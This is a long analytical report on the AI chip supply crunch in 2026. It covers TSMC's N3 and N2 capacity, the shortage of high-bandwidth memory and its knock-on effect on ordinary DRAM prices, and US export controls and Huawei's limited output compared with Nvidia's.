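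These accounts are consistent if TSMC supplies wafers first to the largest buyers whose orders it trusts, whatever those buyers make. In September, Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had obtained more 3-nanometre wafers. Smaller phone and PC customers have less bargaining power. Some might have to keep selling older products for longer or move to N2 sooner than planned.

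TSMC's revenue figures suggest that phone makers missed out on growth more than they lost existing wafer supply. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. Smartphone revenue rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion, while its share of the total fell from 26% to 21%. High-performance computing, TSMC's category for AI, server and PC chips, grew from about $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion, roughly nine-tenths of the total increase. These figures cover every process and include price changes, and phone makers usually buy more in the third quarter, so they are only a rough guide to who got N3 wafers.

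Weak phone sales could free some wafers. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected expensive memory to raise phone prices and turn the small growth phone companies had planned for into a decline of more than 10%. But they estimated that phones would use only 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. A 10% cut would free about 44,000, or roughly eight days of production based on TechNode's capacity figures. Wei also said in April that the expensive phones that use N3 were selling better than cheap ones.

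### The October forecast

On its third-quarter results call on 15 October 2026, TSMC kept its plan to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital investment that year, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion planned in January. It had spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined. Not all of the increase went into extra capacity, since Wei had said in July that TSMC was also paying more for its machines.

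Zhang's account of the call gives the schedule for new N3 factories, including a second one in Tainan, southern Taiwan, that TSMC had just added.

| Factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new factory | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC also expected to more than double its annual N2 capacity in 2027, but 박 reports that it forecast tighter supply that year than in 2026. This can happen if demand grows faster than output. In July an analyst said that many in the market put demand for the most advanced wafers at 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei would say only that the gap was very big. For example, if TSMC could make 100 units in 2026 and customers wanted 130, 23% of demand would go unmet. If output then grew by 25% and demand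 by 40%, customers would want 182 units and get 125, and the unmet share would rise to 31%.

TSMC's outlook worsened between April and October, but the October forecast was not a reversal, because the company had never promised enough wafers for 2027. CNAS wrote in May that Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027, but the transcript of TSMC's April call does not support this. An analyst asked whether supply would still be short in 2027, and the head of investor relations rephrased the question as when "supply can meet the demand". Wei replied that new factories take time and that he expected supply to remain very tight.

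TSMC had an incentive to sound confident about demand when it spoke in October. Asian chip shares were falling that day, partly because investors doubted that AI companies could keep paying for so much infrastructure. But TSMC said it had checked its customers' finances, construction sites and electricity, and that demand still exceeded supply. It was also investing its own money on the basis of that forecast. Analysts' estimates of its 2027 capital expenditure averaged $75 billion, and the bank UBS expected $90 billion.

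Some of the largest announced investments will not ease the shortage soon. In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei gave no timetable and said that the pace would depend on the market.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

Samsung and Intel are TSMC's only competitors in the most advanced processes, and the shortage gave customers a reason to try them. Samsung won orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, although Tesla is also using TSMC for both. Samsung also makes Nvidia's LPU, a processor for running trained models. The US government backs Intel, and Chiam and colleagues point out that American companies could earn political goodwill by ordering from it.

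These orders are still a small part of the market. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC for the computing dies in their 2026 accelerators. Chiam and colleagues consider TSMC's technology clearly ahead, but add that this matters less to a customer who cannot get enough of its wafers.

Switching manufacturers is also slow. Engineers design a chip around one company's transistors and wiring rules, so moving it means redoing much of the design, making test chips and finding out why some fail. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a new manufacturing partner and reaching volume production takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and his figure includes the time needed to prepare new capacity, which a customer could skip by moving to lines that Samsung or Intel already had running.

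Elon Musk instead planned to build his own factory, Terafab, to make AI chips for his companies. In January 2026 he described the choice as "Hit the chip wall or make a fab" (quoted by CNAS). By Wei's estimates, even an experienced manufacturer starting in 2026 could not expect full output before 2029, and Musk's companies had never run an advanced chip factory. In October, 张 reports, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC operated the factory. Such an agreement would give TSMC another site without giving its customers a new competing supplier.

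Any new factory needs ASML's machines. In July an analyst asked Wei whether competitors might take more of ASML's production slots and build large factories of their own. If the supply of EUV machines is what limits production, each machine that goes to Samsung, Intel or Terafab is one that TSMC does not get, and world output will rise little until ASML can make more. Samsung and Intel could still make more chips on existing lines that have spare capacity.

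## The high-bandwidth memory shortage

More logic wafers help AI companies only if there is enough memory to go with them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was already scarce in 2025, when the four largest accelerator designers took more than 90% of the supply. In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both from the same kind of wafer. Buyers of phones and PCs began paying more as a result.

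### Why models need fast memory

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights (another name for its parameters) from memory, because there are far too many to keep on the processor itself. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For a single user, therefore,

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

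Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. A stack of HBM4, the generation that began shipping in quantity in 2026, has 2,048 data lines that each carry up to 8 gigabits a second, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. Together they deliver up to 2,048 gigabytes a second. An ordinary DDR5 module, the kind in a new PC, has 64 lines and delivers about 51 gigabytes a second.

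An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks can read about 16,400 gigabytes a second from memory. If it runs a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each, it has to read 100 gigabytes for each token, so one user can get at most 164 tokens a second. With eight DDR5 modules instead, the limit would be 4. Many large models read only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights still have to fit in memory.

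An accelerator can read the weights once and apply them to many users' requests, so serving one user at a time would waste its capacity. But it also has to read each user's cache, the model's working record of the conversation so far. If the cache for a long conversation takes up 5 gigabytes, the limits are as follows.

| Users at once | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens a second for each user | Total tokens a second |
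|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 156 | 156 |
| 20 | 200 | 82 | 1,640 |
| 37 | 285 | 57 | 2,130 |

Eight 36-gigabyte stacks give the accelerator 288 gigabytes of memory, so the 38th user's data would not fit. Capacity therefore limits how many users can share the machine, while bandwidth limits how fast each user gets an answer.

Models have grown faster than both processor speed and memory bandwidth. 虎嗅网's *存力接棒算力，HBM为什么“脱颖而出”？* (2026) describes growth from 72 billion parameters to 2.4 trillion, and estimates that one copy of the larger model needs 3.6 terabytes of memory, or at least 13 of the accelerators in its example. Over the same period, processors became five times as fast at arithmetic, and memory bandwidth grew more slowly.

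### Making a stack

A memory maker begins with DRAM wafers, makes copper-filled holes through each die, grinds the dies thin and stacks them, usually eight or twelve high. The stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor. HBM4 allows up to sixteen memory dies, but the whole stack can be at most 775 micrometres high, about the thickness of one unprocessed wafer. A sixteen-die stack therefore has less than 46 micrometres for each layer and its joint.

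SK Hynix solders many layers in one heating step and then fills the gaps with resin. Samsung and Micron press the layers together one by one, using heat and an adhesive film. 虎嗅网 reports that SK Hynix's method gives better yields and cooling, and that patents and special materials prevent the other two from copying it. All three are working on hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and so avoids the height that solder adds. SK Hynix intends to use it for HBM5, two generations on, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*.

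One bad layer can ruin a stack. *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026) reports that yields on twelve-layer HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, were as low as 75%. If failures were independent, that yield would imply a success rate of 97.6% per layer. At that rate, 82% of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 68% of sixteen-layer ones.

A working stack still needs the customer's approval, through a process called qualification. An accelerator designer tests samples with its own processor for speed, heat and reliability, and a memory maker that fails can't sell to that customer even if it has the capacity. The delay can be long even when nothing goes wrong. *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"* (박 and 권, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had delivered samples of HBM4E, the next version, by July 2026 but planned mass production for 2027.

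HBM4 made production harder because it has twice as many data lines as HBM3E, and Nvidia wanted each to carry about 11 gigabits a second, well above the standard's 8. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues wrote that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed at acceptable yields and that Micron was behind SK Hynix and Samsung. By October the press was reporting that Nvidia had quietly lowered its requirement (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

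Memory makers used to build the base die on their own DRAM lines, but HBM4 needs one made on a more advanced logic process, and 虎嗅网 reports that TSMC makes some of these dies. HBM supply now depends partly on TSMC, which is short of advanced capacity, although the base dies do not necessarily use its scarcest process.

### The cost in ordinary memory

A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because the vertical connections take up space on every die and stacking wastes some good dies along with the bad. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with HBM4E.

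If a factory moves 100 wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, and each wafer had been yielding one unit of ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory falls by 100 units. The supply of HBM rises by 33 units if each unit takes three wafers, or 25 if it takes four, so total output falls by 67 to 75 units.

HBM can disrupt the whole DRAM market, despite being a fairly small part of it, because each bit takes three to four times the wafer area of other DRAM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits, so it would take 22% to 28% of the wafers.

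Weaker phone and PC sales would free DRAM as well as logic wafers, and Chiam and colleagues estimated how much. The last column below adjusts their figures for the extra area HBM needs.

| Fall in consumer device shipments | Memory freed, million gigabits | Share of all DRAM demand | Share of HBM demand it could meet as HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | 8 to 11% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | 20 to 27% |
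| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | 40 to 53% |

Chiam and colleagues describe the 25% case as freeing nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. That is correct in bits of ordinary DRAM, but the same wafers would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits of HBM. Their own forecast was a fall of 10% to 15%, which they thought was too small to change the market much and believed memory makers had already planned for.

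### Why memory makers held back

In September 2022 SK Hynix announced a new factory in Cheongju, M15X, "for the next upturn expected to come in 2025". The company planned to break ground that October but did not start until about the end of April 2024, according to Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle*. The upturn came roughly when SK Hynix had expected, but the factory was not ready.

The industry's worst slump had come in between. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.73 trillion won in 2023. Micron lost $5.83 billion in its 2023 financial year and started almost 30% fewer wafers than at the 2022 peak. Samsung halved production, according to Morehead.

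Earlier slumps had bankrupted DRAM makers. The industry lost $7 billion in 2008, and the German producer Qimonda filed for insolvency the following January. Japan's Elpida followed in 2012, blaming the excess supply on the industry's factory investments in 2006 and 2007. Micron then bought Elpida. The number of major DRAM producers fell from about 20 in the mid-1990s to six in 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87.6% of branded DRAM revenue.

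Economists described the same pattern in pig farming a century ago. When prices are high, farmers all breed more pigs, which reach the market together and push the price down. The delay is longer for memory, because a new factory takes more time to start producing than a pig takes to raise. Silicon Almanac illustrates the effect with a simple model in which makers order more capacity when prices are high. If new capacity appears immediately, the price settles near the cost of production, but if it takes two years, the price is still swinging between 0.77 and 1.31 times cost years later.

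The surviving producers therefore had good reason to be careful, and with so few left, each could expect to gain from a shortage. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand but also to "deliberate supply discipline among major producers". Each had just lost billions of dollars, so they may have limited supply without coordinating.

Memory makers' caution about expanding explains why the shortage began better than why it continued. Micron planned to invest about $14 billion in its 2025 financial year and $27 billion in the next. SK Hynix's spending rose from roughly 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). By then the makers wanted to expand but had to wait for cleanrooms.

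### When ordinary DRAM became as profitable

Memory makers used to earn clearly better margins on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, which gave them a reason to keep moving wafers to HBM. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues reported that margins on ordinary DRAM had matched or passed those on contracted HBM.

Memory makers had agreed HBM prices in advance, while ordinary DRAM kept getting more expensive. TrendForce's survey, cited by Silicon Almanac, found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that DDR5 prices rose roughly seven- to ninefold in the six months after September 2025, but doesn't say whether these were contract prices or prices for immediate delivery, which usually move more.

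A rise in the price of ordinary DRAM can weaken a maker's incentive to produce HBM. Suppose that, per gigabyte, HBM sells for five times as much as ordinary DRAM and needs three times the wafer area. A wafer of HBM then brings in 67% more revenue than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If the price of ordinary DRAM doubles while the contract price of HBM stays the same, the HBM wafer brings in 17% less than the ordinary one, and the maker also has to pay for stacking.

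Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more in 2027 to get memory makers to allocate extra wafers to HBM. SK Hynix had finished its HBM negotiations for 2027 by late October (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*), but the company did not publish the prices.

### Phones, PCs and cars

AI uses ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. An AI server needs roughly eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's Vera processor has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor and enough for 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites some estimates that data centres would use between 50% and 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

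Consumer electronics companies are poorly placed to compete for the rest. CSIS puts DRAM at up to 30% of the input costs of phones and laptops. At that share, another doubling of DRAM prices would raise a device's input costs by 30%, whereas a 20% increase in TSMC's wafer prices would add only a few dollars to a phone. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20% going into 2026. Apple raised prices on new products in June. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said then that the company had tried to protect customers but that "the situation has become unsustainable". *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reports that graphics cards for PCs were still getting more expensive in November.

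The American electronics chain Best Buy told investors that customers were still replacing laptops despite the shortage, though analysts expected PC shipments to fall in 2026. Cheap devices are the most exposed because memory makes up more of their cost. The shortage also affects products that few people associate with AI. Ericsson reported higher costs for its mobile phone masts, and carmakers cannot easily change suppliers because they take a long time to approve new parts.

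Apple has asked the US government to let it buy memory from Chinese producers for some devices. The main candidate for DRAM is CXMT, which had 9.5% of the market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It is on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* argues that CXMT's new factory in Shanghai would mostly make ordinary DRAM, while Samsung's planned expansions are for HBM and would do little for phone and PC buyers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose the idea and would lose sales if it went ahead.

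### SK Hynix's forecast for 2030

SK Hynix reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78 billion) for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80%. Revenue rose 328% from a year earlier and operating profit rose 632%, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. These figures imply that operating costs rose only about 60% while revenue more than quadrupled, so most of the revenue increase probably came from higher prices. Much of the growth came from ordinary server memory, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

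SK Hynix has signed long-term supply agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements typically run for five years. The price follows the market within a range the two sides agree beforehand, and customers pay deposits, which they presumably risk losing if they do not buy.

SK Hynix also called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, though that includes orders still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. According to 董, the company said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, and that demand would exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is getting harder to make and new factories take years.

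SK Hynix gains if customers believe this forecast, because a buyer who expects five years of shortage will sign a longer contract, put down a deposit and accept a higher price. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025), so the predicted end of the shortage moved back three years within a year.

The deposits are better evidence because customers committed money. But they reflect what customers feared they would need, which may be more than they will use. In October 2025 SK Hynix said that OpenAI's request for its Stargate data centres was more than twice the world's HBM capacity, measured in wafers. According to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025), the two companies had signed only a letter of intent.

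Investors were less confident than SK Hynix. Its shares rose 10.9% on the day of the results but were still down just over 50% from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that AI spending would slow.

권 and 박 report that SK Hynix will build the shells of new factories early but open their cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. This lets the company adjust its expansion if demand changes. The approach is sensible whether or not the forecast of a shortage until 2030 is right, but SK Hynix would have less need for it if it were certain of the shortage.

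### New factories and the risk of a glut

All three producers were investing heavily in new capacity, though CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts that shortages could last through at least 2027. Several factories were due to begin or increase production by the end of that year.

| Factory | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X in Cheongju | full capacity at the end of 2026 |
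| SK Hynix, first phase in Yongin | full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo in Taiwan | significant shipments in mid-2027 |
| Micron, first new factory in Idaho | first wafers in mid-2027 |

Micron broke ground in Idaho in 2022 and originally aimed to start production in 2025. In March 2026 it completed the purchase of a building in Taiwan that already had a cleanroom, and it expects to ship from there a little over a year later. The shorter wait shows how much of the delay comes from construction, but few empty cleanrooms are for sale.

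These projects could end the shortage well before 2030. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that investors were starting to worry about oversupply. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, more than six months sooner than it previously expected. It also warns of double ordering by server buyers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a CSIS analysis, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the AI boom in memory.

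SK Hynix answers that more factories do not mean proportionally more memory, because HBM uses so much capacity per bit. This is true as long as HBM demand lasts. If demand falls and makers move wafers back to ordinary DRAM, every 100 wafers moved add 100 units of ordinary DRAM and remove only 25 to 33 units of HBM. If HBM takes a quarter of all wafers and makers move a third of those back, the supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by 11%, even before counting output from the factories ordered during the boom, which would be opening at the same time.

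Long-term agreements would soften such a fall but not prevent it. SK Hynix's agreements cover a little over half its capacity, and prices under them can still drop to the bottom of the agreed range. Customers with too much memory under contract would also buy less of everything else.

Which forecast is right depends mostly on whether AI companies keep spending. SK Hynix assumes the big cloud companies will raise their capital expenditure by more than 60% in 2027. The Bank of Korea has estimated that if large American technology companies cut back instead, South Korean exports could fall short of earlier forecasts by as much as $100 billion. A glut by 2028 is therefore plausible, but in late 2026 nobody was yet having trouble selling memory.

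### Making the memory go further

Software can partly ease the shortage. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would cut the model in the earlier example from 100 gigabytes to 50, which would double the maximum speed for one user with a short conversation and leave room for more users. The model would lose some accuracy, and engineers can reduce that loss but not always eliminate it.

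Buyers are also reusing DRAM from old data-centre servers and ordering machines with less memory, according to Counterpoint Research. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that SK Hynix is developing high-bandwidth flash, which would apply similar ideas to the cheaper, slower memory that computers use for storage. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese designer, plans to ship a different kind of stacked DRAM in 2027, but *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes it as a product for small AI devices, so it would not replace HBM in data centres.

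The most direct method is to build shorter stacks. Some customers want to move from twelve layers to eight because, SK Hynix told analysts, this gets them more stacks from a limited supply. Twenty-four memory dies make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones. Each stack keeps its full set of data lines, so an accelerator with the same number of stacks loses a third of its memory capacity but none of its bandwidth. SK Hynix expects the larger dies of HBM4E to make up much of the lost capacity.

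Without larger dies, the gain can be small. The accelerator in the earlier example would have 192 gigabytes instead of 288, enough for the model and 18 users. Its maximum output would fall from about 2,130 tokens a second to 1,550, because the weights would take up the same space and leave less for users. The same memory dies would supply 50% more accelerators and each user would get faster answers, but total output would rise by only 9%. The extra accelerators would also need 50% more power, logic dies and packaging, and logic dies and packaging were also scarce in 2026.

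## China's limited access to advanced chips and memory

China's shortage of advanced chips and memory comes mainly from legal restrictions, whereas the wider shortages of packaging, wafers and memory arose because companies had not built enough factories in time. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI accelerators and the machines that make them, and in December 2024 it added HBM to the restrictions. By late 2026 Beijing was also limiting imports of American accelerators that Chinese companies wanted.

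### What the American rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Its main measure of an accelerator is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations a second × bits in each number**

An accelerator can usually do twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying the operations by the number of bits gives about the same score for both. The H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

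The October 2022 rule restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, just met both tests. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 of them. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400. That makes it weak at training, but its memory is slightly faster than the H100's, so it is good at answering users, a task whose speed usually depends on memory.

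The 2022 rule also restricted equipment for making advanced logic and memory chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV lithography machines to China. The Dutch and Japanese governments later restricted some older kinds of machine.

BIS limits the bandwidth density of HBM to 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack that delivers 2,048 gigabytes a second and covers 120 square millimetres would reach about 17. The rule applies to separate stacks, not to memory already built into an accelerator, so a Chinese company with a licence can buy an H200 but not the same memory to use with a Chinese processor.

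### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 the administration said that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 BIS changed its rules to consider applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply to American customers, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. The chips also incurred a 25% tariff when they passed through the country.

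Chinese data centres received far fewer chips than companies asked for. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the figures for applications and approvals, from records that a House committee released in November. The other figures come from Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips |
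|---|---|
| Companies applied to sell | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | over 879,000, Nvidia and AMD |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 H200s |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 H200s each |

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved imports case by case and made the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

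The count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, including the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, whereas Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at around $30,000. If Kessler was right in July, sales from earlier quarters can't make up the difference. Either Nvidia's reported China sales left out most of the chips or the count is too high.

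Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

### The rules in December 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced accelerator could still rent one in another country. BIS closed most of that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule in detail.

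A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s at 16,000 TPP each, less than a twentieth of the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that work as one system. Operators that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

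The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt.

The November rule also affects chip factories. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that TSMC breached the controls by making nearly three million dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2023 and 2024. BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer it has not approved is a restricted data-centre chip, and the rule leaves designers and factories fewer ways to prove otherwise.

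### What limits Huawei

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI accelerators. Since it can't legally use TSMC, it depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose most advanced established process is at 7 nanometres. The last Nvidia accelerator at that node was the A100.

SMIC reached 7 nanometres without EUV by multi-patterning. Its machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which can't print such fine lines close together in one exposure. SMIC splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. Each extra exposure takes machine time, has to line up almost perfectly with the others, and can introduce defects.

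Those defects could greatly reduce output of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two large processor dies. If each die measured 660 square millimetres, a wafer would hold about 81. With 0.1 random defects per square centimetre, the formula used earlier for TSMC gives 42 good dies per wafer, enough for 21 accelerators. With 0.3 defects, it gives 11 good dies, enough for five accelerators. A million accelerators would take about 180,000 wafers at the higher defect rate, compared with 48,000 at the lower one. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, and spare circuits would make some faulty dies usable.

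CSIS reports that Huawei is allegedly testing its own EUV machine, with plans for 5-nanometre production in 2026 and large volumes in 2027. Even a working prototype would need further development before a factory could run it all day.

In 2025 memory seems to have been a tighter limit than SMIC's chip production. McGuire cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators, because it lacked HBM. Each accelerator uses two dies, so Huawei had enough dies for up to 750,000. Many of the dies may also have come from the batch TSMC made, so Huawei's sales in 2025 are a poor guide to how much SMIC can produce.

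Stocks of foreign HBM bought before December 2024 can cover the gap only temporarily. The main Chinese alternative is CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. A million accelerators with eight stacks each need eight million stacks, and CXMT has to learn to stack thin dies without the best foreign equipment. It also has a commercial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM, which was very profitable in 2026. The Chinese government could still press CXMT to favour HBM, leaving less memory for phone and PC makers.

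### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

McGuire estimates total computing power by multiplying the number of accelerators each company makes by their TPP. He uses two scenarios for Huawei. The "median" one already follows the highest public estimates, and the aggressive one doubles it.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei accelerators, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
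| Huawei accelerators, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia accelerators | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Elsewhere McGuire gives 5% for the aggressive case in 2026. In the median case the share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027, even though Huawei doubles its output every year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Huawei's 2025 roadmap listed a lower TPP for the Ascend 950, its main new chip for 2026, than for the 910C.

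McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but most of his assumptions favour Huawei. The US government expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and the aggressive scenario depends on solving the memory shortage. TPP also measures peak speed, and DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. The comparison leaves out China's other chip designers, but also Google, Amazon and AMD.

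In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a later Epoch AI analysis from September, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total at roughly 4% of Nvidia's, which is close to the aggressive case. Huawei had brought forward parts of its roadmap by then, but they still thought it was unlikely to catch up by 2030.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing equipment, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect the Horinger site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

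In September Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger has up to 30% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing, which suggests that it gets only about a quarter as much computing from each watt. China has plenty of electricity to offset inefficient chips, but this does not help a company that can't get enough chips to use it.

### How much the shortage has slowed Chinese AI

If computing power alone determined how good a model was, Chinese developers should be years behind. McGuire says that the computing used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year. A developer with 7% of the leader's computing has a fourteenth as much, so it would reach the leader's present scale after

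**ln(14) ÷ ln(4.2) ≈ 1.8 years**

or about 22 months. The measured gap is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. At the same growth rate, three months corresponds to a 1.4-fold difference in computing. Something else has to account for the remaining factor of ten.

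Comparing the largest sites may exaggerate the difference between American and Chinese training capacity, because no developer uses a whole site for one model. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips. It estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China about 4.6 million, enough for China to match the largest American training clusters at that time, which had around 100,000 chips. CSIS expected that concentrating chips in one laboratory would no longer be enough once a single model needed millions of them, which it thought could happen by 2030.

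Chinese developers also get more from each chip. The shortage gives them a strong reason to look for training methods that need less computing power, and followers avoid many of the failed experiments that leaders run. Some of the saving may come from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) names American models' outputs, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad as the three things that kept Chinese companies close to their American rivals.

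Remote access to foreign data centres gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Matching that would take about 1.7 million Ascend 910Cs, using DeepSeek's figure of 60% of an H100's performance per chip. That is more than Huawei's entire output for 2026 in McGuire's median case. The rental forecast also had capacity reaching the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, but it dates from October, before BIS restricted such rentals.

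The benchmark gap also doesn't capture some of the harm. It compares only models that companies have released, and developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. More importantly, a score measures how well a model answers one question, not how many customers its developer can serve. A company short of chips may train one excellent model but have too few chips to run it widely or try new ideas. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, and McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors.

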